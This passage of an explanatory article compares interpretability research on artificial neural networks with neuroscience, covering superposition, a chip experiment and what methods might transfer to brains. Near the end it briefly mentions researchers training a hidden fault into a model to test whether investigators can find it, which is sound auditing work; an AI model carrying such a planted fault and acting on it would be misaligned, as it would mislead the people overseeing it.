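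Superposition also shows that reasoning can mislead, even when the theory is sensible and the arithmetic behind it is correct. Superposition led many researchers to stop studying neurons directly for several years, and retraining the networks showed that at least some of its best-known examples had another explanation. But Cammarata discovered this with existing instruments, and needed only a reason to doubt the theory and look again.

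### How much of this applies to brains?

The chip experiment's negative results apply to brains more readily than its positive ones. If complete recordings and a perfect wiring map don't explain a chip with 3,510 identical parts, there is little reason to expect them to explain a brain. The experiment shows that a method can produce tidy, brain-like results while missing how a system works, and that nobody would notice without already knowing the answer. It can't show which methods will fail on brains, since some have already worked on them.

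The successes with artificial networks depend on advantages that neuroscientists lack. The method that turns activations into sentences needs helper models that start as copies of the system they describe, and nobody can copy a brain. Cammarata could retrain a network from scratch at many sizes and watch its neurons develop. Shone and Dunlap could switch off one neuron, run the same text again and compare the results. Neuroscientists can't repeat a trial exactly, because the animal changes between trials.

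Some of the lessons may still apply to brains. One is to measure how a neuron affects other neurons and behaviour, as well as what makes it fire. Biologists can already do this with light in worms, flies and mice, though in mice only for a small part of the brain at a time. Another is that a neuron with a baffling mixture of responses may make sense if researchers watch it develop.

Jonas and Kording suggested that neuroscientists should try their methods on systems they already understand. Interpretability researchers now do something similar when they train a hidden fault into a model and see whether an investigator can find it. A new way of analysing brain recordings could be tested the same way before anyone relies on it, by checking whether it can find the chip's adder or a planted fault.
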